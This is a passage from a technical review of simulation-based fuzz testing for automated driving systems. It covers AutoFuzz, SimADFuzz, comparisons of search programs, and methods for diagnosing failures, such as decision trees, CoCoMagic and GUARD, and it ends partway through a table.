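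AutoFuzz uses a genetic algorithm to propose more scenarios than it will run. A small neural network then estimates how likely each candidate is to end in a violation, and AutoFuzz keeps the most promising ones. The network is a surrogate model, a statistical model that predicts the result of a run with less computation than simulating it would take. After every batch, AutoFuzz retrains the network on all the runs so far, so its predictions can improve during the search.

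AutoFuzz then adjusts the weaker candidates among those it has kept. It calculates which small changes to the parameters would most increase the network's predicted chance of a violation, applies them, and checks that the scenario still obeys the grammar. It repeats this until the predicted chance exceeds 0.9, or stops early if the candidate becomes too similar to a violation already found. This adds little time, since preparing a batch of 50 scenarios takes about 10 seconds, while simulating them one after another, at about 40 seconds each, takes 33 minutes.

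### What counts as a different failure

AutoFuzz counts two violations of the same type as distinct if enough of their parameters differ. By default, at least 10% of the parameters that can change must differ, and a numerical parameter differs only if its two values are at least half its range apart. Users can set both thresholds. A categorical parameter, such as a vehicle's colour, differs whenever its two values are not identical.

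In the two-parameter example, 10% of the fields means at least one field. A collision at 12.1 m/s would be a duplicate of run E. A collision at 7 m/s with a pedestrian who steps out after 5 seconds would be distinct from run E, because the speeds differ by 5 m/s, half the 10 m/s range. But in both this run and run E, the car hits the pedestrian before its one-second reaction time is over.

In the right-turn scenario, a failure counts as new if it differs from earlier ones in three fields. The same crash would therefore count again if the car ahead had a different colour and model and the weather had changed. These details may matter to a camera-based system, but the rule does not test whether they affected the crash.

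The thresholds strongly affect the totals. In one test of 300 runs after the initial stage, AutoFuzz found 169 distinct violations with the default settings. When 20% of the fields had to differ, it found 35. When 10% of the fields had to differ and numerical values had to be three quarters of the range apart, it found none, because it could no longer generate a scenario that was different enough.

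Zhong and colleagues would prefer to count the underlying faults. In one collision involving Apollo, the openly available driving system, the car detected a pedestrian too late. In another, it detected a truck in time but chose the wrong speed. An engineer would have to repair a different part of the software in each case. AutoFuzz cannot distinguish these faults because it does not use information from inside the driving system, so someone has to explain the failures after the runs.

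### What AutoFuzz found

Zhong and colleagues tested four driving systems. One uses a neural network to steer directly from camera images. Two follow fixed rules and receive the exact positions of surrounding objects from the simulator. The fourth, Apollo 6.0, was tested in a different simulator.

The main comparison used the camera-based system in four logical scenarios with 26 to 47 parameters. Each search had 1,200 runs and was repeated six times. AutoFuzz found 10% to 39% more distinct violations than the next best method. Apollo was tested in a fifth scenario, a left turn with 11 parameters, with a budget of 240 runs. There, AutoFuzz found 76 distinct violations on average, compared with 51 for the strongest competitor and 16 for AV-Fuzzer, an earlier program.

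Raw violation counts would have been misleading, because only 10% to 24% of AV-Fuzzer's violations across the four main scenarios were distinct, compared with at least 97% of AutoFuzz's. AV-Fuzzer works with just four scenarios at a time, changes them only a little and restarts its local searches from copies of the best one. It found fewer distinct violations in the full 1,200 runs than AutoFuzz's initial stage found in 500. One competitor improved when the researchers added duplicate removal and regular retraining, so part of AutoFuzz's advantage comes from avoiding duplicates.

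The number of failures also depends on how badly the system drives. In one scenario with 700 runs, AutoFuzz found 575 distinct violations by the camera-based system but only 80 and 70 by the two rule-based ones. A mature system might fail far less often. If it failed in one random run out of 1,000, there would be a 61% chance of no failure in the first 500 random runs. In that case, the neural network would have no failures to learn from, and the search would depend entirely on the distance scores.

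The failures were useful for repairing the camera-based system. For each of the four scenarios, Zhong and colleagues took 200 cases in which that system had committed a violation and had one of the rule-based systems drive in 100 of them. They retrained the camera-based system on the runs that the rule-based system completed successfully. The retrained system passed between 75 and 100 of the remaining 100 cases. The old version had failed all of these cases, so the test does not show whether retraining introduced failures in cases it had passed.

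The rule-based system completed as few as 47 of its 100 scenarios, even though it was given the position of every object. The crashes in the other 53 may still have been avoidable, because the system may have driven badly. Zhong and colleagues counted collisions by the camera-based system only if the object was in view and the car had not stopped, and they checked some by hand. They did not use a reference driver model to decide which collisions were preventable.

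### A score can point the search the wrong way

AV-Fuzzer scores a run by comparing the distance the ego vehicle can safely travel with the distance it needs to stop. DriveFuzz, another program from the same period, scores a run by adding up signs of rough driving, such as hard acceleration and braking, and including how close the vehicle came to another road user. It also varies the weather and puts puddles on the road.

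Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024) constructed two T-junction scenarios in *SimADFuzz* to show what such a total can miss. In the first, the ego vehicle brakes for one car and later for another further along the road. In the second, it has to brake for both in quick succession at the junction, which gives it less time to recover. DriveFuzz gives both a score of 22.25, made up of 14 hard accelerations, 8 hard brakings and 0.25 for a closest approach of 4 m.

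That last figure is 1 divided by the distance in metres. The car would have to come within 0.8 m of another road user for the distance to add as much to the score as one more instance of hard braking. A search guided by this score could therefore favour jerky driving over near misses.

Yang and colleagues' own program, SimADFuzz, uses a neural network to predict the chance of a violation from the positions, speeds and headings of all vehicles throughout the run. The network predicts a 14% chance for the first scenario and 48% for the second. A second model estimates the risk from the shape of the road. SimADFuzz also replaces vehicles that hardly move or only drive away from the ego vehicle, because they are unlikely to cause a conflict.

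### Comparisons with random choices

AutoFuzz's main comparison does not include random sampling. Zhong and colleagues compared the two in only one scenario, where they also removed parts of AutoFuzz to see how much each contributed. The complete program found more distinct violations than random sampling, but they show the difference in a chart without giving the number. The Apollo test did not include random sampling either.

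SimADFuzz has a clearer result. In the 2025 journal paper, it found 28 distinct violations in three hours, while a version that selected and altered scenarios at random found 10. Both were tested on InterFuser, a research system that combines data from several sensors. In the December 2024 preprint, Yang and colleagues reported 24 against 14 for a similar test with ten pedestrians per scenario instead of five.

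The comparison is less equal than it looks, for two reasons. The random version still built new scenarios from old ones, so it did not sample the whole parameter space independently. SimADFuzz also needed 1,000 simulated scenarios to train its models, and these do not appear to count towards the three hours. Each scenario covered 50 m, so if InterFuser drove them all at its top speed of 5 m/s, they would add up to 2.8 hours of simulated driving. That matters less to a tester who reuses the trained models for many searches, but it could nearly double the time needed for a single three-hour search.

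SimADFuzz also found more distinct violations than three other programs in ten-hour searches on two maps. With InterFuser it found 111, compared with 52 for TM-Fuzzer, 50 for DriveFuzz and 10 for AV-Fuzzer. With LMDrive, a system built on a large language model, the counts were 55, 41, 31 and 6. SimADFuzz treats violations as distinct if they happen more than 10 seconds or 30 m apart, so a single steering fault that shows up at five junctions counts as five violations. These figures are therefore not comparable with AutoFuzz's.

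### Five search programs from the same starting point

In *Empirical Evaluation of Simulation-based Fuzz Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026), the same three researchers, Yang, Zhou and Chen, later examined how far such rankings can be trusted. They gave five programs the same starting scenarios, the same rules for detecting violations and ten hours per search. The testing took about 500 hours in total. The table shows the average number of distinct violations by InterFuser on two maps.

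| Program | Town01 | Town05 |
|---|---|---|
| ScenarioFuzz | 81 | 65.5 |
| DriveFuzz | 63 | 63 |
| TM-Fuzzer | 54 | 116 |
| AV-Fuzzer | 34 | 63 |
| SAMOTA | 27 | 26.5 |

TM-Fuzzer finds fewer violations than DriveFuzz on the first map and nearly twice as many on the second. It adds traffic near the ego vehicle during the simulation, and Yang and colleagues think this works better on Town05's multi-lane roads. The number of violations found also depends on the starting scenarios. SAMOTA found 10 violations by LMDrive from one set of 100 scenarios and 50 from another set on the same map, although the researchers had generated both sets the same way.

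Even a single program's results vary widely between studies. In the SimADFuzz paper, AV-Fuzzer found a total of 10 violations by InterFuser on two maps, but in the later comparison it found an average of 34 on Town01 alone. The two studies used different starting scenarios, and the later one also counted failures to reach the destination. A new program's lead over AV-Fuzzer in one study is therefore weak evidence of how large its lead would be in another.

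Yang and colleagues left AutoFuzz out of their study because its code is too closely tied to CARLA's public benchmark for driving systems, so the study does not show whether AutoFuzz is better than its successors. They also left out random sampling, so the table ranks the programs but does not show whether any of them is worth its extra complexity.

They also tried a measure from ordinary software testing, the share of the code under test that gets executed. It was useless for InterFuser, where the five programs all reached between 32.40% and 32.45%. Nearly every run passes sensor data through the same few steps and into the same neural network, so runs that end differently can execute identical code.

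### Crashes that were someone else's fault

Search programs can raise their scores by creating situations that the ego vehicle has no chance of handling. Yang and colleagues checked 100 of TM-Fuzzer's reported violations by hand and found that the ego vehicle had not caused 13 of them, including 12 of the 34 collisions. In one collision found during the study, LMDrive was crossing an intersection legally when another car ran a red light.

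They then added three filters. Under the first, the ego vehicle is responsible for a collision if its front hits something, but not if another car hits it from behind. In a side impact, it is responsible unless it was standing still. The second filter ignores lane crossings that last less than five seconds. The third allows a long stop if other road users ahead are also stationary or barely moving.

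In a new test, the filters reduced 36 reports to 16 without removing any genuine violations, lowering the share of false reports from 61% to 12.5%. The initial 61% is much higher than the 13% in the first check, apparently because the standard had changed. The first check accepted all 44 lane crossings as genuine, whereas the second rejected 12 of 14, treating brief crossings as harmless. Brief crossings may still be dangerous, since even at InterFuser's 5 m/s, a car can travel 25 m on the wrong side of the road in five seconds.

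The point of impact is also only a rough indicator of fault. If another driver runs a red light and the front of the ego vehicle hits that driver's car, the filter classifies the crash as the ego vehicle's fault. Both remaining false reports involved a car that had made an illegal turn. A comparison with a reference driver model would avoid this problem because it does not depend on who caused the crash.

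### What practitioners thought of AutoFuzz

Researchers tested all of these programs on openly available driving systems. For *From Research to Practice*, Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people at a car manufacturer whether such methods would be useful in their work. They do not name the company, but two of the four authors work at Volvo Cars.

Four practitioners first proposed 12 open questions about testing, and five rated them. Two questions tied for the highest rating, 4.4 out of 5. One was how testing should change for end-to-end systems, which use machine learning to turn sensor data into driving decisions without the traditional separate modules. The other was how to argue that testing of such a system is complete. From 1,389 papers, the researchers selected 17 that addressed these questions and presented a summary of each to the 21 practitioners.

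The practitioners found AutoFuzz promising but could not easily use it. Many of their scenarios are recordings of real drives, which their tools cannot fully search or modify. AutoFuzz needs to be able to move a pedestrian, slow down the car ahead or change when either of them reacts, which is not possible in a fixed recording. The company's infrastructure also could not yet run arbitrary simulations on a large scale. The company would therefore have to rebuild much of its toolchain before adopting AutoFuzz.

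Their second concern was the number of parameters. Even simple situations need many, and the practitioners found it unclear which ones the studies had varied and how the search methods handled so many. AutoFuzz's test scenarios had between 11 and 47 parameters. Zhong and colleagues also show a scenario with 328, in which the camera-based system hits a child, but they did not include it in their comparisons.

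EpiTESTER, a genetic algorithm that Lu, Ali and Yue published in 2024, addresses this problem by using a neural network to estimate which parameters matter most and temporarily fixing the others, so that the search concentrates on fewer dimensions. The practitioners rated it highly useful, partly because their database of scenarios keeps growing. Song and colleagues do not report how it compares with random sampling. The method can also miss failures that depend on a parameter it has wrongly judged unimportant, for as long as that parameter is fixed.

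The practitioners' third objection was a lack of realism. They preferred methods that learn from recorded traffic or restrict the search to plausible behaviour. They doubted that a real camera would record anything like an image with individually changed pixels. But they took seriously a strange-looking test with a specially patterned T-shirt, because they had seen clothing colours cause a system to miss pedestrians. They also valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car can still handle.

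These opinions come from one company and from summaries presented in a workshop, so they are better evidence of what would keep engineers from trying a method than of how well it would work. The practitioners asked for a common framework for comparing the methods. The comparison of five programs is a step towards one, although it used only research and open-source systems in a single simulator.

Of the 17 papers, 16 were about generating critical scenarios and only one was about the completeness of testing. Engineers can use a search like AutoFuzz to find failures to fix, but not to decide when to stop testing. If it finds nothing new for a thousand runs, the software may have become safer, or the search may be stuck on variations of the same few scenarios, as AV-Fuzzer was.

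## Pedestrian emergency braking: describing where the failures lie

After a search with a program like AutoFuzz, an engineer may have hundreds of failed runs without knowing how many faults caused them. A short description of the conditions in which the system fails would be more useful. In *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018) developed a search that produces such descriptions as it runs. They tried it on an automatic emergency braking system with engineers at IEE, a company in Luxembourg. This braking system only assists a human driver, but an automated driving system also has to detect pedestrians and brake in time.

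### Nine parameters and a narrow definition of failure

A sensor in the braking system measures the position and speed of objects ahead and calculates the time to collision. If that time is short, a camera component identifies the object, and a controller applies the brakes if necessary. The researchers varied nine parameters in PreScan, a commercial simulator.

| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Speed of the car | 1 to 90 km/h |
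| Speed of the pedestrian | 1 to 18 km/h |
| Pedestrian's starting position (two parameters) and direction | Ranges that depend on the road |
| Road | Straight, five ramps, or eight bends with radii of 5 to 40 m |
| Rain or snow | None, or four levels of either |
| Fog | None, or five shades of grey |
| Visibility | 10 to 300 m |

The four road and weather parameters alone have 11,242 combinations. A simulation took 1.2 minutes on average, so running each combination once, with the same car speed and pedestrian, would take more than nine days.

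The study looked for cases where the system detects a pedestrian but brakes too late. A run counted as a failure if it met three conditions from the system's specification. The pedestrian had to be within 50 cm of the sensor's field of view, the system had to detect the pedestrian with more than 50% confidence, and the car had to hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h. A collision at 25 km/h therefore counted as a pass, as did a collision at any speed if the camera never recognised the pedestrian.

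The search had a goal for each condition: a small distance, high certainty and a high impact speed. Ben Abdessalem and colleagues used NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps the goals separate, whereas DriveFuzz adds its goals into one score. One scenario dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. Suppose three collisions have the same distance. One at 50 km/h with 60% certainty and one at 40 km/h with 90% certainty do not dominate each other, so the algorithm ranks them equally. Both dominate the third, at 35 km/h with 55% certainty, so it ranks lower.

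### A decision tree from twelve runs

A decision tree splits runs into groups, one condition at a time, so that each group contains mostly failures or mostly passes. The twelve runs below were invented as an example.

| Run | Speed | Pedestrian starts | Light | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 km/h | Behind a parked car | Day | Pass |
| 2 | 34 km/h | In the open | Dusk | Pass |
| 3 | 38 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Pass |
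| 4 | 42 km/h | Behind a parked car | Day | Pass |
| 5 | 45 km/h | In the open | Day | Pass |
| 6 | 48 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Pass |
| 7 | 52 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Fail |
| 8 | 55 km/h | In the open | Day | Pass |
| 9 | 58 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Fail |
| 10 | 62 km/h | In the open | Day | Pass |
| 11 | 66 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Fail |
| 12 | 70 km/h | Behind a parked car | Dusk | Fail |

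To choose a split, the software needs a measure of how mixed a group is. A common one is the Gini impurity. If a share p of the runs in a group failed, it is

impurity = 2p(1 − p)

The impurity is 0 if all runs in the group have the same result, and 0.5 if half of them failed. For all twelve runs, p is 4/12 and the impurity is 0.44. The software tries every split and averages the impurity of the two resulting groups, weighted by their size. Splitting by parked car gives 0.33, splitting by light gives 0.29, and splitting at 50 km/h gives 0.22, the lowest value. All six slower runs passed, so that branch is not split further.

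Of the six faster runs, only the four with a parked car failed, so a second split on the parked car separates the failures from the passes perfectly. Reading down the branches gives the rule "fails when speed exceeds 50 km/h and the pedestrian starts behind a parked car". The 50 km/h threshold is only the midpoint between the fastest run in the slower group, at 48 km/h, and the slowest failure, at 52 km/h.

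### Association and cause

The rule fits all twelve runs, but so does "fails when speed exceeds 50 km/h and it is dusk", because every fast run with a parked car took place at dusk and every fast run without one took place by day. The runs give no basis for preferring either rule, and tree-building software may pick whichever parameter comes first in the table. An engineer would investigate how the system handles hidden pedestrians if they trusted the first rule, but how the camera performs in low light if they trusted the second.

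A genetic search makes such coincidences likely. If an early failure combines a parked car with dusk, its offspring tend to inherit both. Soon most of the recorded failures have both, and more runs of the same kind would not correct this.

Changing one condition and keeping everything else the same does help. The table shows what to expect when an engineer repeats run 9 this way.

| Change to run 9 | If only the parked car matters | If only the light matters |
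|---|---|---|
| Remove the parked car, keep dusk | No collision | Collision |
| Keep the parked car, change to daylight | Collision | No collision |

If neither rerun ends in a collision, the failure occurs only when both conditions are present. If both reruns end in a collision, either condition may be enough on its own, or the cause may be something not in the table, such as the pedestrian's dark coat. The reruns establish a cause only in the simulator and only near run 9, so the engineer should repeat the comparison at other speeds.

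### Letting the tree steer the search

Ben Abdessalem and colleagues started with 100 varied scenarios and ran five rounds of the genetic algorithm. They then built a tree from all the runs so far and continued the search separately within each group where more than half of the runs had failed. After another five rounds, they built a new tree. Building the trees required no extra simulations.

One early decision tree was built from 1,200 scenarios, of which 21% had failed. Its first split separated bends with a radius of 10 to 40 m, where 41% of scenarios failed, from all other roads, where 2% did. Two more splits, on the pedestrian's direction and on a walking speed of at least 7.2 km/h, isolated 230 scenarios, of which 69% failed. This group covered a quarter of the parameter space and contained over 60% of the failures. A later tree, built from 3,367 scenarios, had three failure regions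 that together covered about 8% of the space, with failure rates between 63% and 83%.

These rates come from runs selected in a search for failures, so they do not give the probability that a random scenario in the region would fail. The final trees classified 89% of the failures correctly but only 77% of all scenarios, so many passes lay inside the failure regions. The researchers measured both figures on the runs they had used to build the trees, so the figures do not show how well a tree would predict new runs.

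The baseline was NSGA-II without the trees. Each method ran 15 times, for 24 hours each time. In total, the baseline found 411 distinct failures and the tree-guided search found 731, or 78% more. Two scenarios counted as distinct if they differed in a single road or weather parameter, or clearly differed in one of the others, so these totals are a poor measure of the number of faults.

The study did not include random sampling, but a later one did. *Guiding the Search Towards Failure-Inducing Test Inputs Using Support Vector Machines* (Sorokin, 2024) tested an automated parking system that had to keep at least 0.8 m away from a crossing pedestrian while moving. With about 1,000 simulations per search, random sampling found 28 distinct failures on average and the tree-guided method found 69. A third method, which replaced the trees with support vector machines, found 93.

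A decision tree can only draw boundaries parallel to the axes, so each region is a box. If failures occur when a fast car meets a slow pedestrian, and the car speed at which they begin changes gradually with the pedestrian's speed, the box will include many combinations that pass. A support vector machine can draw a curved boundary, but an engineer cannot state that boundary in a sentence, which is why Ben Abdessalem and colleagues had preferred trees. The parking test had only three parameters, so it does not show whether the advantage would hold with nine.

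Both methods can also miss failure regions entirely. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024), in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?*, argue that searches which rank scenarios by Pareto dominance do not cover the whole area in which a system fails. So a part of the tree with few failures may be safe, or the search may have run few scenarios there.

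### What the engineers made of the regions

The researchers showed diagrams of three regions to three senior engineers at IEE in two two-hour meetings. Only one of the engineers had worked on the study. In one region, the car travels faster than about 36 km/h round a bend with a radius of 15 to 40 m, and a pedestrian crosses slowly. In another, the pedestrian moves faster but in a much narrower range of directions.

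The engineers found the regions easy to understand and consistent with their experience. On a bend, a pedestrian enters the camera's field of view late, which leaves little time to brake. A pedestrian who runs across the road will usually get out of the car's path unless they run towards the car. The engineers suggested using a camera with a wider view or adding a second camera, and warning drivers to slow down on curved roads.

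The most valuable result came from an early tree that did not show bends as a failure region, which contradicted what the researchers knew. They traced the omission to an error in the time-to-collision output, which had caused some collisions to count as passes. The error would have been hard to notice by reading through individual failures, because those collisions were not among them.

The published regions also need some trimming, because they extend to 90 km/h, the top of the original speed range. A car that follows a bend of radius r at speed v needs a sideways acceleration of v²/r. At 60 km/h and a radius of 15 m, that is 18.5 m/s², about twice what ordinary tyres can provide on dry asphalt, so a real car would slide off the road before it reached the pedestrian.

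### Removing false and unavoidable failures

Getting from a table of runs to a repaired fault takes more than a tree or a search. The engineer should first remove failures that the simulator produced. The same scenario can pass once and fail the next time, as in Waymo's repeated evaluations. Testers call such a test flaky. According to *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026), Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn found in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025) that a third of the scenarios they ran in the CARLA simulator were potentially flaky.

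*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) puts the share at 1% to 5%, depending on how the researchers defined a failure. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found that it was as high as 74% of tests in some set-ups.

Repeating each failed run a few times is therefore worth the extra computing time. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) goes further and combines the results of several simulators. But discarding every flaky test is risky. If a run fails three times in ten because messages inside the driving software arrive in a different order, the same failure may happen on the road.

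The next step is to set aside the crashes that no system could have prevented. Regulation 157 uses a reference driver model to identify them. Suppose reruns of the constructed example show that the parked car affects the outcome but the light does not. The parked car hides the pedestrian until the ego vehicle is 22 m away, and the ego vehicle can brake at 8 m/s². It needs 23.6 m to stop from 70 km/h, so run 12 would end in a collision even if the software reacted instantly. A reference driver model that starts to brake after 0.3 seconds could stop in time only from about 59 km/h or less, so run 11 is also set aside, which leaves runs 7 and 9 to explain.

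### Grouping failures and ranking parameters

With thousands of runs, many of the remaining failures will be nearly identical. *Clustering-based Criticality Analysis for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2023) describes the usual approach of grouping concrete scenarios by the vehicles' paths. Similar parameters do not guarantee similar paths, since a collision at the front of the car can become one at its side if the pedestrian arrives slightly later.

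*Dynasto* (2026) notes that two cut-ins with slightly different sideways offsets look different as lists of coordinates, so grouping runs by raw position can separate runs that belong together. Its method first removes near-duplicates, using a distance threshold that the researchers calibrated on about 100 scenarios sorted by hand. It then assigns each time step of a run a code for what is happening and groups the runs by these higher-level events. An engineer can then examine one or two runs from each group.

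In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026) grouped failures of a commercial truck driving system during merges and cut-ins. They had disturbed each simulated run with a sequence of small random errors, and they used principal component analysis to find the few patterns that account for most of the variation among these sequences. The patterns showed which types of failure were common and which moments in a run most influenced the outcome. The researchers then turned the typical patterns back into disturbances and ran them, which is a stronger check than a good fit to old runs. The new runs reproduced failures in the same scenarios and in similar ones.

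Sensitivity analysis ranks parameters by how much the result changes when they do. In the constructed example, suppose the software starts to brake t = 0.7 seconds after the pedestrian comes into view. From speed v in metres per second, with braking a = 8 m/s², the car needs

stopping distance = tv + v² / (2a)

The stopping distance at 58 km/h is 27.5 m. Raising the speed by 10% adds 4.5 m, weakening the brakes by 10% adds 1.8 m, and lengthening the delay by 10% adds 1.1 m. The delay has the smallest effect of the three, but developers may be able to shorten it by much more than 10%. Cutting it to 0.3 seconds would save 6.4 m, so it could still be the best parameter to work on.

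Changing one parameter at a time also hides effects that depend on a combination of parameters. Removing the parked car makes no difference at 40 km/h, where the test vehicle stops in time anyway, but at 58 km/h removing it determines whether the vehicle does. A decision tree shows this because the parked car appears only on the branch for higher speeds.

### The smallest change that removes a failure

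A failed run may contain rain, a cyclist, three other cars and a parked van, most of them irrelevant to the failure. Delta debugging, a method from ordinary software testing, removes part of the scenario and runs the rest. If the failure remains, the smaller scenario replaces the original. If the failure disappears, the method tries removing other parts, and then smaller ones. It stops when removing any single remaining element would make the failure disappear.

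In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) adapted the method to simulators whose results vary between runs, by repeating runs and comparing the outcomes statistically. They tested it on software that assigns lifts to passengers and on a small wheeled robot. The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, because they no longer contained events that added randomness. The same gain may not occur with cars, but traffic scenarios also contain many events unrelated to the failure.

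For numerical parameters, the engineer looks for the smallest change that turns a failure into a pass. Run 9 passes if the engineer lowers the speed from 58 to 50 km/h, or makes the pedestrian visible 5.5 m earlier. These changes are in different units, so deciding which is smaller takes judgement.

Neither change repairs the software. *ROCAS* (2024) describes a tool that alters the settings of the driving system as well as the traffic situation. It searches for the road user that triggered an accident and the wrong setting that made the accident possible. The researchers tested it on Apollo and on LAV, a research system, using 144 cases ranging from collisions to needlessly long routes. In the constructed example, such a search would find that run 9 passes once the delay falls below about 0.36 seconds.

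### Perception, prediction or planning

The delay could arise in perception, which detects the pedestrian; in prediction, which estimates where the pedestrian will go; or in planning, which decides to brake. An engineer can find the source by replacing one component's output with the correct answer. If run 9 passes when the simulator supplies a perfect list of objects, late detection contributed to the crash. If the run still fails, the engineer also supplies the pedestrian's true future path. If it fails again, the problem is probably in planning or the brakes.

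*Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (2024) automates this using the messages that components send each other. After finding the responsible component, the software replaces some of that component's messages and reruns the scenario, halving the range of possible messages each time until it finds the responsible one. For 200 messages, this takes about eight reruns. Because no two runs are exactly alike, the method matches messages between runs by the vehicle's state.

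Some crashes could be prevented in more than one way. In run 9, faster detection would prevent the crash, but so would a planner that slows down beside parked cars. *From Ambiguous Tickets to Ranked Hypotheses* (2026) cites a study of 221 bugs in robotics software, which found that failures often involve several components even when the repair affects a single file. The paper itself ranks possible causes of incidents involving automated heavy vehicles using only the recording of the incident, which is useful when nobody can rebuild it in a simulator. End-to-end systems are harder to diagnose because they may have no separate outputs to replace.

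After a repair, the engineer reruns the failures that led to it. If developers cut the delay from 0.7 to 0.5 seconds, the car can stop from almost 55 km/h. Run 7 now passes and run 9 still fails, so a new tree would split at 56.5 km/h, midway between runs 8 and 9, instead of at 50 km/h. The engineer also needs to rerun the old passes, since a repair can cause failures elsewhere. Waymo found this when braking earlier led to more simulated collisions with pedestrians.

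### CoCoMagic: rules for what an update changed

Repeating old runs shows whether an update changed known results. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025), by Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues, presents CoCoMagic, a program that searches for new scenarios in which two versions of a system behave differently. The researchers compared the original InterFuser with a version they had retrained on additional data.

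CoCoMagic does not need to know the correct speed or path for a scenario. It uses expectations about how behaviour should change, for example that the car should slow down if a pedestrian appears ahead or if the weather turns from sunny to rainy. The program runs a scenario with and without such a change and measures how far the car falls short of the expectation. With E for that shortfall, counted as zero if the car behaves as expected, the search maximises

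difference = |E(new version) − E(old version)|

In one case, CoCoMagic put a pedestrian on a crossing and added rain. The original version stopped at a safe distance, but the retrained version hardly slowed down and passed close to the pedestrian.

The researchers ran each search ten times, with a budget of 500 simulations per run. The average difference was 1.55 for CoCoMagic, 1.11 for random sampling and 1.01 for an ordinary genetic algorithm, so the ordinary algorithm did slightly worse than random sampling. CoCoMagic also found more distinct cases under most settings, but the ordinary algorithm found more when the researchers required cases to be very unlike each other and accepted smaller differences.

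To explain the differences, CoCoMagic uses RuleFit, a method that builds many small decision trees and turns each path through a tree into a rule. RuleFit then gives each rule a weight, drops the rules that contribute little, and predicts the difference for a scenario by adding up the weights of the rules that apply to it. The weights also rank the remaining rules by influence. In an example from the paper, a speed above 70 km/h combined with fog adds 2.5 to the predicted difference.

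The researchers applied RuleFit to 2,573 cases from all their searches, including 606 in which the versions did not differ. It produced about 29 rules with two conditions each. The new version did worse when the car was moving slowly and a pedestrian on the left was extremely close, and better when the car was moving slowly in the dark. A single pass rate for each version would not have shown that the new one was better in some conditions and worse in others.

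The predictions were off by 0.71 on average, which is large compared with average differences of 1.0 to 1.6. But models with up to 2,000 rules were hardly more accurate. Every case in which the versions differed matched at least one rule, but this is weak evidence that the rules explain the cases, since one very broad rule could match them all.

CoCoMagic reran every promising case twice and used the median of the three results. This removed 53 of 412 initial alarms, or 13%. Without the reruns, some of the rules might have described quirks of the simulator.

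Four industry experts rated the ten most important rules an average of 4.0 out of 5 for clarity and 3.8 for helping to decide what to test next. They did not judge whether the rules were true, and Yousefizadeh and colleagues present them as starting points for investigation, not as diagnoses. To test the rule about the pedestrian on the left, an engineer would move that pedestrian a few metres away, leave everything else unchanged and run both versions again.

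## GUARD: estimating the boundary between passing and failing

When a search finds no failures in a part of the parameter space, that part may be safe, or the search may have hardly tested it. In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Tu, Suo and colleagues present GUARD, a method that distinguishes between these two cases. They work at Waabi, a driverless truck developer, and at the University of Toronto.

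GUARD needs each run to return a number, such as the smallest distance between the ego vehicle and another road user. The run passes if this number reaches a threshold. From the completed runs, GUARD estimates the probability of passing for every combination of parameter values, including those not yet simulated, and divides the parameter space into three regions. In the safe region, the probability of passing is at least α, a confidence level that the engineer chooses. In the unsafe region, the probability of failing is at least α, and the rest of the space is unknown. With α at 0.7, a combination with a 65% chance of passing is unknown and one with a 75% chance is safe. Raising α makes the unknown region larger and the other two more reliable.

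### Predicting a run from its neighbours

GUARD's surrogate model is a Gaussian process. For any combination of parameter values, it predicts a result μ and a standard deviation σ for the uncertainty of that prediction. In the pedestrian crossing described earlier, a car at 8 m/s stopped 6.7 m short of the pedestrian's path, and a car at 14 m/s needed another 10.3 m to stop in time, a clearance of −10.3 m. An engineer who has only these two runs wants to predict the clearance at speeds in between.

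The model needs a kernel, which is a formula for how similar two runs are. Suppose it is exp(−d²/18), where d is the difference in speed in m/s. Runs 3 m/s apart then have a similarity of 0.61, and runs 6 m/s apart have a similarity of 0.14. Suppose also that clearances typically vary by s = 10 m. The predictions are

μ = kᵀ K⁻¹ y

σ² = s² (1 − kᵀ K⁻¹ k)

Here y lists the measured clearances, k lists the similarity of the new run to each completed run, and K contains the similarities of the completed runs to each other. The prediction is a weighted sum of the measured clearances. For a new run at 11 m/s, both completed runs get a weight of about 0.53, and the sum is about −2 m. The table shows how adding a third run, at 11 m/s, changes the predictions.

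| Speed | Prediction from two runs | Chance of passing | After a run at 11 m/s | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 1.9 m, σ = 5.2 m | 64% | 2.6 m, σ = 1.1 m | 99% |
| 11 m/s | −2.0 m, σ = 5.9 m | 37% | −1.1 m (measured) | 0% |

With α at 0.7, 10 m/s and 11 m/s both start in the unknown region. After one more run, 10 m/s is in the safe region and 11 m/s is in the unsafe region. The new prediction at 10 m/s is within one standard deviation of the true clearance, which is 1.7 m.

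The formula for σ does not contain the results y, so for a given kernel the uncertainty depends only on where the runs are in parameter space. A surprising collision does not increase it. GUARD partly makes up for this by refitting the kernel every 50 runs. It estimates separately for each parameter how quickly the result changes, because a step of 0.001 in road curvature may matter more than a step of 1 m/s in speed.

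### Choosing the next run

GUARD places runs with a rule called straddle, which dates from 2005. In its original form, each candidate gets the score

1.96σ − |μ − threshold|

and the candidate with the highest score is run next. A normally distributed result falls within 1.96 standard deviations of its mean 95% of the time, so the score is positive exactly when the 95% range around the prediction includes the threshold. GUARD replaces 1.96 with 0.5. The table compares the two versions for three invented candidates and a threshold of 0.

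| Candidate | Predicted clearance | σ | Score with 1.96 | Score with 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 m | 0.3 m | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| B | 1.5 m | 0.5 m | −0.52 | −1.25 |
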